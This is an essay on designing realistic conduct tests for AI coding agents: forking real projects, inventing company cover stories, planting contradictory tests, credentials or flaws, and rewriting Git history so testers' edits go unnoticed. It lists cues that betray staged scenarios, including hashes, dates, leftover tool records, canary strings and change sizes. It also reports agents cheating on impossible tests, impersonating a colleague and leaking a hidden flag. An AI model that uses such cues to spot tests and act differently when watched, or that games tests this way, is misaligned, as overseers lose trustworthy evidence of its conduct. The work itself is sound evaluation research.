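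Business applications are scarce even among projects that follow domain-driven design, a method of organising code around the concepts of a business. *Domain-Driven Design in Practice* (2026) used keywords to sort 2,502 of these projects by sector. About 44% were general software and another 25% had no identifiable sector. Financial services accounted for 6.12% and government for 0.48%, or about 12 projects. A tester who needs a financial program still has about 150 to look through in this collection.

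Company codebases are also much larger. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tests agents that review code, reports an average of more than 100,000 source files in two companies' repositories, compared with about 3,000 in open-source ones. Savenkov (2026), in *CIDR*, adds that open-source collections under-represent business logic and decades-long development histories. That is plausible, but Savenkov gives no measurements and works for a company that licenses private code.

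None of these counts covers internal policy. An open-source project usually has a guide for contributors and perhaps a code of conduct. It rarely has rules about who may open a customer's file, because it has no such files. If a scenario depends on such a rule, testers have to write it themselves, and nothing in the project's real history will support it.

### Putting a company around the code

The most useful cover story is that a company maintains its own version of the project. Companies do this when upstream has rejected a change they need, when they rely on a release that upstream no longer supports, or when the code has to work with their internal systems. The story explains why the copy is on a private server, why it stopped following upstream at an old release, and why the newest commits come from people the agent doesn't know. It also lets the scenario include employees, managers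 and internal rules, while the real contributors appear only in the older commits.

The company's fork needs a few ordinary commits of its own, such as a changed default or a connection to an internal login system. They make the story believable. Without them, the planted element is the only difference from upstream, and an agent that compares the two will find it immediately.

Other stories suit narrower cases. In one, the agent helps a volunteer prepare a change for upstream. This needs no invented company and works well for the contradictory test, but it gives the agent no reason to encounter private records. In another, a company has copied a library into its own larger application. This allows almost any subject, but testers have to write the application, and the invented part soon becomes larger than the real one.

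Testers can also start from a project that already belongs to a company, because the project's history should look more like that of a workplace. *A Dataset of Enterprise-Driven Open Source Software* (2020) collects such projects because volunteers' work is over-represented on GitHub. Inventing a different company for the scenario is still safer, since a planted scandal could harm a real company's reputation, just as it could a real contributor's.

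*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), the best-known example of an invented company with real code, is a capability test. Its fictional software firm has its own servers for code, documents, task management and chat. The firm's graph database is "based on JanusGraph", a real open-source project, and its other products come from projects such as OpenSearch and llama.cpp. An agent might have to download JanusGraph from the firm's server and get it running. Language models play the agent's colleagues, each with a name, a job and a list of projects.

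Tasks set in the firm that sells a graph database can cover subjects outside the database itself, such as payroll. In one finance task, the agent fills in a US tax form using the firm's accounts and a file of research wages, and has to ask the finance director about two ambiguous questions. These records belong to the firm, so the database's real code can stay as it is.

Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours on 175 tasks, or roughly 17 hours each. The environment would also need changes before anyone used it to test conduct, starting with the firm's name, which is part of its web addresses. But it did give agents new ways to misbehave. One agent couldn't find the right colleague in the chat program, so it gave another user that colleague's name.

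*TheMCPCompany* (2025) later built on the firm's servers to test agents with large sets of tools, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues adapted three of the servers for 356 scenarios about conduct. In the second study, 35% to 49% of runs, depending on the model, failed before the agent had a chance to do harm, typically because it got stuck on a website, a login or a tool. Current models would get further, but a run can still end early at any service added to the test.

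In *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), another capability test, people and coding agents carried out research projects from scratch and discussed them in the chat program Slack as they worked. This avoided having to invent conversations about finished code, and it produced about 3,000 messages tied to 14 real repositories. People wrote 35.0% of the messages and substantially rewrote another 35.2%. The researchers still had to correct messages that didn't match the code and replace real API keys (passwords for online services) with fake ones. The presence of those keys suggests that planting a credential in a chat log is realistic. The drawback is that projects started for a test have no long history.

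None of these studies ran the same scenario with and without its cover story, so nobody knows how much a company reduces an agent's suspicion.

### Choosing something the model knows less well

Once testers have a list of projects whose subject fits, they can look for one that models are less likely to have memorised, though every way of doing this has drawbacks.

The most common approach is to use recent work. Badertdinov and colleagues keep adding new tasks to their benchmark, and they mark any result that includes issues older than the model's release. SWE-bench-Live takes the same approach. In 2025, Badertdinov's group compared seven open models on SWE-bench Verified and on new tasks from March and April of that year. All seven did worse on the new tasks. DeepSeek-V3-0324, for example, scored 39.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 21.3% on the new tasks.

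Memorisation is only one possible reason for that drop. People had checked the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while an automatic process chose the new ones and let through some that nobody could solve from the description. Comparing two batches of the new tasks avoids this problem. Only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on the March and April tasks than on the January ones, falling from 31.1% to 26.7%. So there was little sign that models had memorised tasks a few months old, and the larger drop from SWE-bench Verified to the new tasks remains hard to interpret.

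A recent base commit also helps only for a while. A commit that is newer than every current model will be older than next year's models, so testers have to keep updating the fork and fitting the planted element in again. Even a recent commit can contain mostly old code. Most of the code in this month's version of Django is years old, and models have had plenty of chances to learn it.

A little-known project may stay unfamiliar to models for longer. The models Liang and colleagues tested located bugs less reliably outside the 12 SWE-bench projects, although the other projects in that study were popular too. But obscure projects tend to have thin histories. Even among the 5,000 most-starred projects in 2017, Borges and Valente found a median of 393 commits and 25 contributors, and a quarter of the projects had 102 or fewer commits. Less popular projects probably have fewer. An agent looking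 for the reason behind a strange test in such a project may find nothing, which removes one of the main benefits of a fork.

Exceptions include specialist tools with few stars but ten years of steady work. Testers have many projects to search. The second version of Badertdinov and colleagues' collection has working environments for tasks from 3,617 projects.

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) relied on licences instead. For the public part of their benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro*, they used only projects with copyleft licences, which they expected to discourage companies from training on the code. OpenAI found that models recalled these tasks less than those in SWE-bench Verified, but the tasks were also newer and had rewritten descriptions, so the licences may not explain the difference. AI developers can still collect public code whatever its licence, and testers can't check what they collected.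 Copyleft also makes some cover stories less believable, because a company that sells closed software would usually avoid building a copyleft library into its product.

Private code is the strongest protection, and it can solve the subject problem too. Deng and colleagues bought 18 private codebases from startups. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the startup tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Some of that gap may come from the models' unfamiliarity with the startup code, but that code may also have been harder, and Deng and colleagues didn't separate the two effects.

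For legal reasons, Deng and colleagues can't release the startups' code, so nobody else can rerun those tasks. Savenkov's collection partly solves this problem. It contains 4,687 private repositories from companies in areas such as financial technology and online retail, most with their version history, and researchers who qualify can get access under a restricted licence. A second team could study the same code, though readers still couldn't inspect it. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the code to the model's developer, which the code's owner may not allow.

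*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), a benchmark for code review, combines several of these considerations into a score out of 100. A project can earn up to 30 points for substantive human reviews, 25 for recent activity, 20 for its tests, 15 for a steady volume of pull requests and 10 for having few stars. The benchmark excludes projects that score below 60.

People testing agents' conduct could use much of this points system, because reviews and active development make a project's history worth copying. But a points system lets strengths in one area make up for weaknesses in another, and a charting library is unsuitable for a test that involves patients, however carefully its code is reviewed. It makes more sense to require a suitable subject and use the score only to rank the projects that have one.

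### What happens after publication

Publishing a fork lets other researchers check the results, but it also shortens the fork's useful life. Developers train models on public code, and a published fork includes the planted element, often alongside a paper explaining its purpose. A later model could learn that this particular contradiction in this particular library is a test, and its good behaviour there would not be evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

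Agents may also find published material during a test. Li and colleagues share their benchmark's answers only on request, because agents found the repository containing them while the benchmark was in development.

A public benchmark can quickly stop being useful even without a proven leak. OpenAI reports that the best scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models improved a lot in that time, so the rise doesn't show how much exposure to the public tasks contributed.

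A simple precaution against accidental exposure is a *canary string*, a long random string that testers put in every published file. Developers can keep the tests out of their training data by searching for the string and dropping any file that contains it. Testers can also ask a later model to complete the string. If it can, it has probably trained on some of the files, but a failure proves little. The precaution works only if developers do the filtering, and it misses copies from which someone has removed the string. An agent that saw the string in a fork would also know it was in a test, so testers have to remove it before each run.

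Testers can password-protect a fork by publishing it as an encrypted archive, often with the password written beside it. A web crawler will save a file it can't read, but a researcher can open it in seconds. An agent with internet access can open it too, and anyone who opens it can upload the contents without a password. Password protection works better than a canary against careless collection because it doesn't require the developer to do anything. Transcripts can still reveal the whole scenario unless testers protect them in the same ways.

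A stronger option is to withhold most of the tasks. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) released 24 of the 100 tasks in their capability test, *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, and kept the other 76 private. Practising engineers wrote the tasks for 87 open-source projects. Each task consists of a request for a change that nobody has published and a solution by the same engineer. The median request is 148 words, and the median solution changes 471 lines. The researchers compared the tasks with almost 500,000 records from 93 public datasets and found no duplicates.

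The benchmark also uses recent code. Half of the base commits date from 4 September 2026 or later, and the researchers ran the models in the first ten days of October. But Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that the projects' code is probably in the training data. They withhold the task instead, which fits the earlier evidence that a memorised task matters more than a familiar project.

Nearly all the tasks use the upstream code unchanged. One is a full fork, because it adds about 250 lines to the database library SQLAlchemy and builds the task on them. Another uses a payments program that the task's author owns, which is a cheap way to get business code without a contract with a company.

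The drawback is that outsiders can inspect only a quarter of the benchmark. Building it also took a lot of skilled work, with 39 engineers contributing and 17 of them writing the tasks that survived selection. The design needs one change before it could test conduct, because the agent reads in its instructions that hidden tests will grade its work.

Withholding has another use in a propensity test. Suppose testers write 40 scenarios, choose 20 at random to publish and keep the rest. For each new model they can calculate

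$$g = m_{\text{withheld}} - m_{\text{published}}$$

where $m$ is the proportion of runs in which the agent misbehaves. For models from before publication, $g$ should be close to zero. If it rises for later models, they are behaving better in the scenarios they could have seen, and it is time to retire the published ones. The random choice matters, because testers who publish their mildest scenarios would get a gap from the start.

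### Django or seaborn?

Two of the SWE-bench projects, Django and the statistical charting library seaborn, illustrate these criteria. The file counts in the table come from *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models understand code.

| | Django | seaborn |
|---|---|---|
| Python files | 2,894 | 151 |
| Tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 231 of 500 | 2 of 500 |
| Contradictory test | Fits | Fits |
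| Leaked credential | Fits, since websites need database and email passwords | Only a key for publishing releases |
| Personal records | Has code for user accounts, but no users | Nothing suitable |
| Cover story | A company still supports an old release for its websites | A company keeps its own chart style |

Both projects have been public for more than ten years and are popular, so neither counts as unfamiliar. Nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django, so an old Django issue is a much riskier choice than a new one. Both projects have permissive licences, so a modified copy is easy to publish.

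For the contradictory test alone, seaborn is the better choice. It has about a twentieth as many files, so a tester could realistically read all the code that the new test has to agree with. Also, many of its behaviours, such as default colours and the order of categories, are conventions that developers could disagree about. But one developer wrote most of seaborn, so an agent would find fewer people in its history to consult.

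Django suits a scenario about credentials, especially if the company's fork comes with a small website that uses it. For a scenario about personal records, testers would have to build a larger application on top of Django and fill it with invented people. They would do better to fork an application that already handles such records, such as OpenMRS, and invent only the patients.

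## How can an element be planted without contradicting the rest of the project?

Testers have to make the planted element consistent with the rest of the project. The code, documents and records that make a real project convincing can also contradict what testers add, and an agent can search them in seconds.

Suppose the function in the Python library calculates how many tick marks to draw on a chart's axis. For an axis 2 units long with a tick every half unit, it returns 4, because the documentation says to leave out the tick at the far end. The planted test expects 5, which includes that tick. Developers could easily disagree about this. The new test should contradict the documentation and the existing test of the same function, but it has to agree with everything else:

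| What the test must agree with | What could go wrong | What testers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Calling code | Another function relies on getting 5 | Find every call and confirm that it works with 4 |
| Other tests | The new test has a different layout or ignores shared test data | Model it on its neighbours |
| Documentation | A tutorial shows a chart with 5 ticks | Read every page that mentions the function |
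| Change log | The project lists all changes, including new tests, but not this one | Follow the project's habit |
| Configuration | The usual test command skips the new test, or automatic checks should have rejected it | Run that command, and have a reason why the failing test got in |
| Naming style | `test_should_be_five` appears among names like `test_ticks_empty_axis` | Copy the pattern |
| Version numbers | A comment says "new in 3.0" in a copy of version 2.8 | Match the version or leave out the comment |
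| Issue numbers | The test cites issue 4821, but the newest issue is 4650 | Cite no issue |
| Authorship | The author has no other commits | Give an invented colleague some ordinary work too |
| Dates | The test is older than the function | Date it after the function's last change |

Most of these checks take minutes, but checking the configuration can be harder. Many projects test each proposed change and reject it if any test fails, so an agent may wonder how a failing test got in. In a company's fork, a developer might have committed it straight to a branch that isn't tested automatically. The build service's configuration files usually list the branches it covers, so testers need to make sure that this branch isn't among them.

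The calling code and documentation also affect what the result means. If a tutorial shows 5 ticks, an agent that makes the function return 5 may have honestly concluded that the rest of the documentation was out of date. The planted test would look natural, but the testers couldn't tell whether the agent had cheated.

Leaving out a detail is often safer than inventing one. A comment in a planted test that cites issue 4821 looks authentic, but the number has to fit the date, and it mustn't belong to a real issue about something else, which the model might have memorized. A test without a comment avoids both problems.

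Testers also have to choose between editing the existing test and adding a second one. ImpossibleBench tried both, and GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks with an added test but on 76% when the expected value in the existing test was changed. Perhaps two tests that disagree make the mistake more obvious than a single test that disagrees with a description. Adding a test also leaves unchanged any lines that the model may remember. Testers should use the same method throughout, because cheating rates from the two aren't comparable.

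### Four places to put the test

Testers can leave the new test uncommitted, commit it on top of the copied history, insert it among older commits, or start a new history that already includes it. As Git's *Viewing the Commit History* explains, `git log` shows each commit's hash, author, date and message. The four placements look quite different there:

| Placement | What `git log` shows | What else an agent could notice | Hashes that match upstream |
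|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted change | Nothing | `git diff` prints the planted lines by themselves | All |
| New commit at the tip | The planted commit as the newest entry | The test is very recent | All except the new one |
| Commit inserted into the past | The planted commit among others from that time | Missing signatures, odd dates or misplaced tags | Only those before the insertion |
| New history from one import | A single entry for the whole project | Every line has the same author and date | None |

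An uncommitted change is the easiest to make, but it is also very easy for the agent to notice. Coding agents commonly run `git status` and `git diff` to review their own work, and these commands would show the planted test as the only change before the agent had edited anything. The agent might also discard the change to get a clean starting point. An uncommitted change works well if the scenario is that the user was halfway through writing the test and asked for help.

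An element that is supposed to be recent, such as a test a colleague added last week, can be planted in a new commit at the tip of the project's history. Adding a few ordinary commits before and after it makes it less conspicuous, and a company's fork would need some commits of its own anyway. This approach is probably the best choice for most scenarios because it leaves the genuine history intact.

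Inserting a commit into the past makes sense only if the scenario depends on the element's age, for example if a test is supposed to have been failing for two years. Testers then have to rebuild part of the history.

Starting a new history with a single commit hides the planted test well from Git's commands, because its lines come from the same commit as all the others. Companies sometimes import a release this way. But the agent can then no longer look up which of the two tests came first.

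### Why an insertion changes every later hash

According to Git's documentation, stored objects never change after Git creates them. To "edit" an old commit, testers have to create a new version of it and of every commit that follows.

As an illustration, take a project with 12,000 commits in a single line. Testers insert a commit, X, after number 11,400. The first 11,400 commits keep their hashes. Commit 11,401 used to contain the hash of commit 11,400 as its parent, but now it has to contain the hash of X:

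$$h'_{11401} = H(t'_{11401}, h_X, m_{11401})$$

As before, $t$ stands for the hash of the project's files and $m$ for the names, times and message. The dash marks a new value. Commit 11,401 has a new hash, so commit 11,402 has a new parent hash and therefore a new hash too. This continues to the end, so the last 600 commits all get new hashes, although X adds only a few lines. Their files also change, because each later snapshot has to include the planted test, but the new parent hash alone would be enough to change each commit's hash.

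Some of those 600 commits will cite others by hash. Git adds such a citation automatically when someone reverts a commit. If commit 11,700 reverts commit 11,450, testers have to put the new hash of 11,450 in the message of 11,700 before Git calculates the hash of 11,700, because that calculation includes the message. They therefore have to rewrite the commits from oldest to newest. This order always works, because developers can cite only commits that already exist.

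If testers rebuild everything first and correct the message of commit 11,700 afterwards, they change its hash again, along with the hashes of the 300 commits after it. This makes any citations of those commits wrong again. A citation of commit 11,200 needs no correction because that commit is older than the insertion.

### Carrying the test forward

Git's *Rewriting History* explains that `git rebase` can reapply a series of commits. It treats each commit as a set of changes, so lines planted in one commit carry forward into later versions. It doesn't correct the hashes in commit messages or move release tags, so testers have to do both themselves.

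`git filter-repo`, the tool mentioned earlier for replacing contributors' names, handles both automatically. But according to its manual, Ubuntu Manpages' *git-filter-repo*, it works with complete file contents instead of changes. If testers add the planted lines to an existing test file in an old commit, the next real commit that changed the file will replace it with its own full version, and the planted lines will disappear. The manual recommends `git rebase` for this kind of edit.

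Putting the planted test in a new file avoids the problem, because no later upstream commit replaces that file. The manual describes grafting, which gives an existing commit a new parent without changing the commit's files. But if testers only graft commit 11,401 onto X, its files won't include the planted test, so the log will show the commit's real author deleting the test. Testers have to filter out that deletion, as one of the manual's examples does for another file.

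If testers insert a file on a side branch, they may also have to add it to the commit that merges the branch. When the tool automatically corrects commit messages, it leaves a cited hash unchanged if the shortened hash could refer to more than one commit or matches no commit in the original copy. It lists these cases in a file so that testers can correct them by hand.

### Signatures, tags and dates

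A developer's signature on a commit covers the commit's contents, including its parent hash, so the signature becomes invalid when testers rebuild the commit. Testers can't make a new one without the developer's private key.

`git filter-repo` removes the signatures from commits and tags. Even commits older than the insertion can lose theirs, because Git stores commit signatures in extra headers, which the tool strips from every commit it exports. Those older commits then get new hashes, so the 600 in the example is a minimum. `git rebase` keeps the signatures on commits before the insertion, so in a project where maintainers sign everything, the signatures would stop at the planted commit. A project with few signed commits is much easier to rewrite.

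Release tags can expose a planted element if testers don't update them after rewriting the history. Suppose release 2.7 is commit 11,200, release 2.8 is commit 11,800, and testers use `git rebase` to insert a planted test after commit 11,400. The tag for 2.7 needs no change because it comes before the insertion. But if testers forget the tag for 2.8, it will still point to the original upstream commit, and Git will keep the 400 old commits between the insertion point and that release. An agent could then find the planted test immediately by comparing release 2.8 with the current branch.

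Moving the tag solves this but creates a smaller contradiction, because release 2.8 in the new history includes a planted test that the public release lacks. An agent that has the public source archive could notice the difference. Inserting the test after the latest release avoids both problems and, in this example, leaves at most 200 commits to rebuild.

Dates need attention because Git records two for each commit. The author date is when someone wrote the change, and the committer date is when someone created the commit in its present form. A plain `git log` shows only the author date. By default, `git rebase` sets the committer date to the current time, so 600 commits from different months would all appear to have entered the project today. An agent could see this by running `git log --format=fuller`.

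`git rebase` has an option that copies author dates into the committer dates, but this can put the committer dates out of order. Author dates often go backwards, since a change written in March may enter a project after one written in May. Git's history commands rely on committer dates never going backwards, according to a warning that Kristoffer Haugsbakk added to Git's documentation in November 2025. It is better to restore each commit's original committer and committer date, which `git filter-repo` keeps. The planted commit's date should fall between those of its neighbours.

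Finally, `git filter-repo` leaves records of its work in a folder inside `.git`. One file matches each old hash to its new one, and another lists the first changed commit, which would lead an agent almost directly to X. Testers need to delete this folder, because Gui found that agents on difficult tasks often list and read Git's internal files. The tool normally deletes the old commits, but if testers limit it to part of the history, it leaves them in place and testers have to repeat the clean-up that removes future history.

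### Checking the result

After planting the test, testers should build the project from scratch and run all its tests. Every existing test should give the same result as before, including the ones that already failed. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) applied a similar rule to planted faults, keeping a fault only if every test that had passed before still passed, and ignoring tests that had already failed. It also required that some possible test could reveal the fault, because a change that no test can detect may not be a fault.

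Unreliable tests would confuse this comparison, so testers should exclude them first. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) includes this step in its instructions for a model that plants bugs in real projects. The instructions also tell the model not to leave comments like "introduce bug here", which suggests that models can make mistakes this basic.

In the running example, there should be exactly one new failure, and it should occur because the function returned 4 instead of 5. A failure caused by a misspelled import would look much the same in a summary. *WitnessGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can demonstrate bugs, likewise rejects a planted bug if the failure has another cause.

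A contradictory test must also keep failing after an honest fix. Zhong and colleagues' validity check removed 8.8% of the edited tests and 3.4% of the added ones. Added tests seem easier to get right, but a model's work on them still needs checking.

Testers can compare the fork with a clean upstream copy kept outside the test environment. `git diff` should list only the planted test and the changes that support the cover story. WitnessGym's rules help keep this list short. They require a small edit in the project's own style and forbid changes to build files, configuration and any function's public interface.

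If testers have rewritten the history, they also need to compare the individual commits. Git's manual describes `git range-diff`, which pairs corresponding commits from two versions of a history and shows how they differ. In the example, it should pair all 600 rebuilt commits with their originals and leave only X unpaired. The only differences should be corrected citations and perhaps some lines next to the planted ones. The command ignores merge commits, so testers have to check those separately, and they should compare the dates too.

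### Can a reader pick it out?

None of these checks show whether the planted test looks natural. For that, testers need readers who don't know which test was planted. They could show each reader the planted test with 19 real ones from the project and ask which one doesn't belong. The real tests should include some odd ones, because otherwise a reader could pick out the planted test just because it deliberately contradicts the documentation.

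Models can serve as extra readers. If 40 independent sessions each picked one of the 20 tests at random, about two would pick the planted one. Six or more correct picks would happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time, so that result would be a good reason to rewrite the test. Repeated sessions with one model aren't fully independent, and a human developer may notice different things, so a better check would use several models and at least a few people.

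This check is stricter than the real situation, because the readers know that something is out of place, whereas an agent working on a task may never consider whether anything is.

A capability test suggests that small artificial changes stand out. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) had 12 models review hardware designs. Some contained bugs that language models had made while writing the code, and others contained bugs that the researchers created by changing a single operation in correct code. On the same designs, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%).

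The researchers' explanation is that a swapped operator is one visible mistake in otherwise correct code, while a natural bug is surrounded by code that a model wrote to look right. But the reviewers caught nearly all the bugs of both kinds, and hardware code differs from a Python library. The reviewers were also looking for mistakes, not for signs that someone had planted them. Still, the result is a reason to write the whole planted test as a developer who believed 5 was correct would have written it, instead of copying the old test and changing one digit.

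An element that nobody notices may be broken. In the same study, most models at first seemed to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one generator, partly because the automatic checks that decided what counted as a bug had errors. Testers should confirm that an element works before concluding that it is well hidden.

### An automated version

In *GraftyVul*, Ram, Horner and colleagues (2026) automated much of this process for security flaws. They started with real flaws that a security company had found in its clients' software and recreated similar ones in other projects. They built the dataset for security research, including tests of repair tools, and did not study agents' conduct.

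Each host project came with three scripts. One set up the program and hid a flag, a secret string that nobody could reach through normal use. Another ran the project's existing tests, and the third checked whether an attack had retrieved or changed the flag. Five agents then worked in sequence:

1. The first agent traced how the original flaw let untrusted data reach a dangerous operation.
2. The second planned a similar flaw for the host project and wrote acceptance criteria.
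3. The third added the flaw without seeing the criteria. It could submit its work only after the existing tests passed.
4. The fourth wrote an attack, which had to fail on the original project and succeed on the altered one.
5. The fifth reviewed the flaw and the attack against the criteria. If it rejected them, the work went back for another attempt, and the run ended after three rejections.

In one case, the original program created database accounts by pasting a caller's password into a database command, so an attacker could include extra commands in the password. The system recreated this flaw in a Python web application by adding a feature that sets up a database account for each new customer.

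Out of 1,361 completed runs, 301 (22.1%) produced a flaw with a working attack. People then inspected these flaws and rejected 89 because the third agent had found the hidden flag and written it into the new feature, so the attack could retrieve it without exploiting a real weakness. That left 212 usable flaws (15.6% of completed runs), covering 23 of the 35 types of weakness the researchers attempted. A run cost $2.69 on average, so each usable flaw cost less than $20, not counting the human inspection.

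The rejected samples had passed the existing tests, the attack check and the model's review. To see what else could get through, Ram and colleagues told the third agent to cheat in four ways, using six of the original flaws. After they excluded attempts that had produced a good flaw anyway, these were the results:

| What the agent tried to submit | How often it got through |
|---|---|
| Cosmetic changes with no flaw | 0% |
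| An unrelated, trivial flaw | 8.5% |
| A different type of flaw | 11.1% |
| An obvious, contrived flaw | 33.3% |

The checks were good at confirming that a flaw existed but much worse at rejecting flaws that looked artificial. An artificial-looking flaw is a minor defect in a security dataset, but in a test of conduct it could reveal to the agent that the whole scenario was staged.

Ram and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the original flaw in the new version. Three readers matched 42 samples to ten possible originals and were right 59.5% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. This shows that the new flaws resembled their originals, but not that they fitted their new projects.

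The host projects were also small demonstration and reference applications, and the researchers had written two of them. In a project with ten years of history, the new customer-account feature would also need documentation, a believable author and a reason to exist. A pipeline for tests of conduct could reuse the first four steps, but its reviewer would need to work through the consistency list as well, and people would still have to read the results.

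### Making sure the agent encounters it

An element can fit the project and still be useless if the agent never sees it. When Zhong and colleagues hid the altered tests from the agents, successful cheating fell almost to zero. An agent can't easily tailor its code to a test it can't read, so the low rate doesn't show that the agents had become more honest.

Testers can make an element hard to miss by putting it at the top of the README or in the only file that the request mentions, but this can also make it look staged. A better approach is to choose a task that leads the agent to the element through normal work, so the user doesn't need to point to it. The contradictory test works well because the agent will see it fail as soon as it runs the tests. For a leaked credential, the task might involve a connection error, so that the agent has to open the settings file that contains the key.

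Testers should record whether the agent opened the relevant file or saw its contents in a command's output. If it did neither, the run is not evidence of how it would have behaved, and counting it as good conduct would make the agent look better than it is. A few trial runs will show how often agents miss the file. If only one agent in five finds the credential, testers should change the task before making the credential more conspicuous.

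### The cost of each extra element

Adding evidence to support a planted element can undermine the scenario. Suppose testers worry that the planted test looks unexplained, so they write an issue in which a user asks for the tick at the far end. The issue needs a number, an author and a date earlier than the test's commit. It should probably also have a reply that leaves the question open. If a maintainer agrees with the user, an agent has a good reason to make the function return 5, and the scenario no longer measures cheating.

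A planted flaw often needs a second element planted with it, because the project's tests may catch the flaw. Self-Play SWE-RL instructs the model to remove or weaken those tests. In a fork with a visible history, that change to the tests needs its own commit, author and reason.

Each element has to agree with the ten kinds of material in the list above and with every other element. For $k$ elements, the number of comparisons is roughly

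$$10k + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

This gives 10 comparisons for one element, 21 for two and 60 for five. The comparisons aren't equally difficult, and the count doesn't include repeated work. If testers change a date or name late, they have to repeat the comparisons that depend on it, and if the element is in an old commit, they also have to rebuild the later history again. They should settle the wording, authors and dates of every element before rewriting any commits, then make all the insertions in one pass.

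## How well have planted elements fitted their projects in practice?

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) offers the best public record of planting many elements in well-known projects. Its final, in August 2025, was a capability test. The competing systems were explicitly tasked with looking for flaws, so an artificial-looking flaw did less harm than it would in a test of conduct.

The final had 48 scored challenges built from 24 real projects, with 63 flaws. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, inspired by old ones, so that a model couldn't recall a published answer. A few were real flaws that turned up while the organisers were preparing the challenges.

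In 16 challenges, a system had to search the whole project, as if its developers had just tagged a release. In the other 32, it received a proposed change and had to work out whether the change introduced a flaw. The first group contained 33 of the 63 flaws and the second contained 30.

Eight of the proposed changes contained nothing planted, and the review's list of projects shows no scored flaws for seven of the whole-project challenges. A system therefore couldn't assume that there was always something to find, which is a good feature to copy. Anyone can download and inspect the challenges from AIxCC's *Open Source Archive*, so later models may learn them in training.

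### Three protocols that don't exist

One of the projects was curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, was curious about what the organisers had added. In October 2025, Stenberg, in *AIxCC curl details*, went through the five curl challenges, all of them proposed changes. Four of them contained six flaws:

- **Three invented protocols.** Each came with a handler, the code that lets curl use a protocol, and each handler tried to use a memory address that points to nothing, which crashes the program. One of the protocols was called "totallyfineprotocl", misspelling included.
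- **A header parser.** New code read the `X-Powered-By` line of a web server's reply and copied its value into a space of 64 bytes, so a longer value would overwrite other memory.
- **A login method.** The organisers added it to curl's code for DICT, a protocol for looking up words. It contained a debugging message that could treat outside text as formatting instructions.
- **A table of seconds.** The code looked up the current second in the table but forgot about leap seconds, when a clock can show 60.

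Stenberg found the flaws straightforward and suspected that many current tools would catch them, but thought the bigger obstacle was probably the number of other issues those tools report. One such tool had recently listed more than 600 potential problems in curl itself.

Zhang and colleagues found, however, that no finalist could trigger two of the six curl flaws, because the attacking input had to go through several cryptographic steps. Stenberg was reading excerpts that the organisers had published, and a flaw can be obvious to someone reading the code but very hard to trigger. That difficulty doesn't help a test of conduct, where the agent reads the code and may wonder why it is there.

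Zhang and colleagues found even more openly labelled backdoors in the Linux system manager systemd, the Java library Commons Compress and curl. These backdoors were marked with a "flag" string, the usual name for the hidden secret in a security contest. Repairing the code only required deleting the backdoor, and a capable model would know from the label what kind of exercise it was in.

The consistency list from the previous section shows where each planted element fails:

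| Planted element | Items it fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "totallyfineprotocl" | Naming style, documentation, calling code | The name is a joke, and no server or program uses the protocol |
| The two other handlers | Documentation, calling code | Their protocols are invented too |
| `X-Powered-By` parser | Calling code | The header mainly advertises a server's software, so curl has little reason to store it |
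| DICT login method | Documentation | Dictionary servers would have to support the method too |
| Table of seconds | Possibly calling code | The mistake is believable, but curl needs a reason to look up seconds in a table |
| "Flag" backdoors | Naming style, calling code | The label belongs to a contest, and the code has no honest purpose |

These judgements rest on excerpts and short descriptions, which don't cover the authors, dates or change log. The table of seconds fits best because it depends on a wrong assumption that real developers make. The protocol handlers fit least well, and having three of them adds to the problem because an agent that has seen one will recognise the next.

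Five of the flaws in shadowsocks-libev, a program for getting around internet censorship, were the same mistake at different places in one large function. Some systems recognised the pattern and fixed every instance at once, so three teams repaired flaws that their systems had never triggered.

Stenberg later heard that the organisers had considered putting old flaws back into the projects. Stenberg didn't know why they hadn't done this for curl, but a likely reason is that they wanted to avoid memorised answers. An old flaw fits well because the project's own developers wrote it, but its description and fix are public, and the surrounding code may have changed since. A method like GraftyVul's, which recreates a real flaw in a different project, avoids the memorised answer but loses the natural fit.

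### Size alone could separate the changes

The proposed changes had another weakness, visible only by comparing their sizes. Those with planted flaws ran from 163 to 1,407 changed lines, while those without ran from about 3,200 to more than a million. A system could have identified which of the 32 changes had a planted flaw by applying a cut-off of 2,000 lines, without reading any code.

This is an inference from the ranges that Zhang and colleagues published. They don't make the point or report that any team used it. Size would also only have helped a system decide whether to keep looking for the flaw, not find it.

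A simple way to measure such a clue is

$$A = P(s_{\text{clean}} > s_{\text{planted}})$$

where $s$ is the size of a change picked at random from each group. If size reveals nothing, $A$ is about 0.5. In the final it was 1. If size had been unrelated to planting, the eight clean changes would have been the eight largest about once in 10.5 million times.

Someone probably wrote the smaller changes for the competition, while the larger ones probably collected a long stretch of upstream work. Testers who plant by hand can easily make the same mistake. Suppose they ask an agent to review ten changes to the Python library, one of which contains a colleague's backdoor. If the other nine are bulky upstream merges, the planted one will stand out by its size before the agent reads any of its code.

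A better method is to take 20 real changes of similar size and plant a flaw in ten of them, chosen at random. Testers can then compute $A$ for other simple features, such as the number of new files, the length of the commit message and the hour of the commit. A value near 0 is as revealing as one near 1.

### Defects that nobody planted

Real projects also have flaws of their own. All seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge found at least one flaw that the organisers hadn't planted. Zhang and colleagues count 25 such flaws in 10 projects, and the finalists' systems repaired 12 of them.

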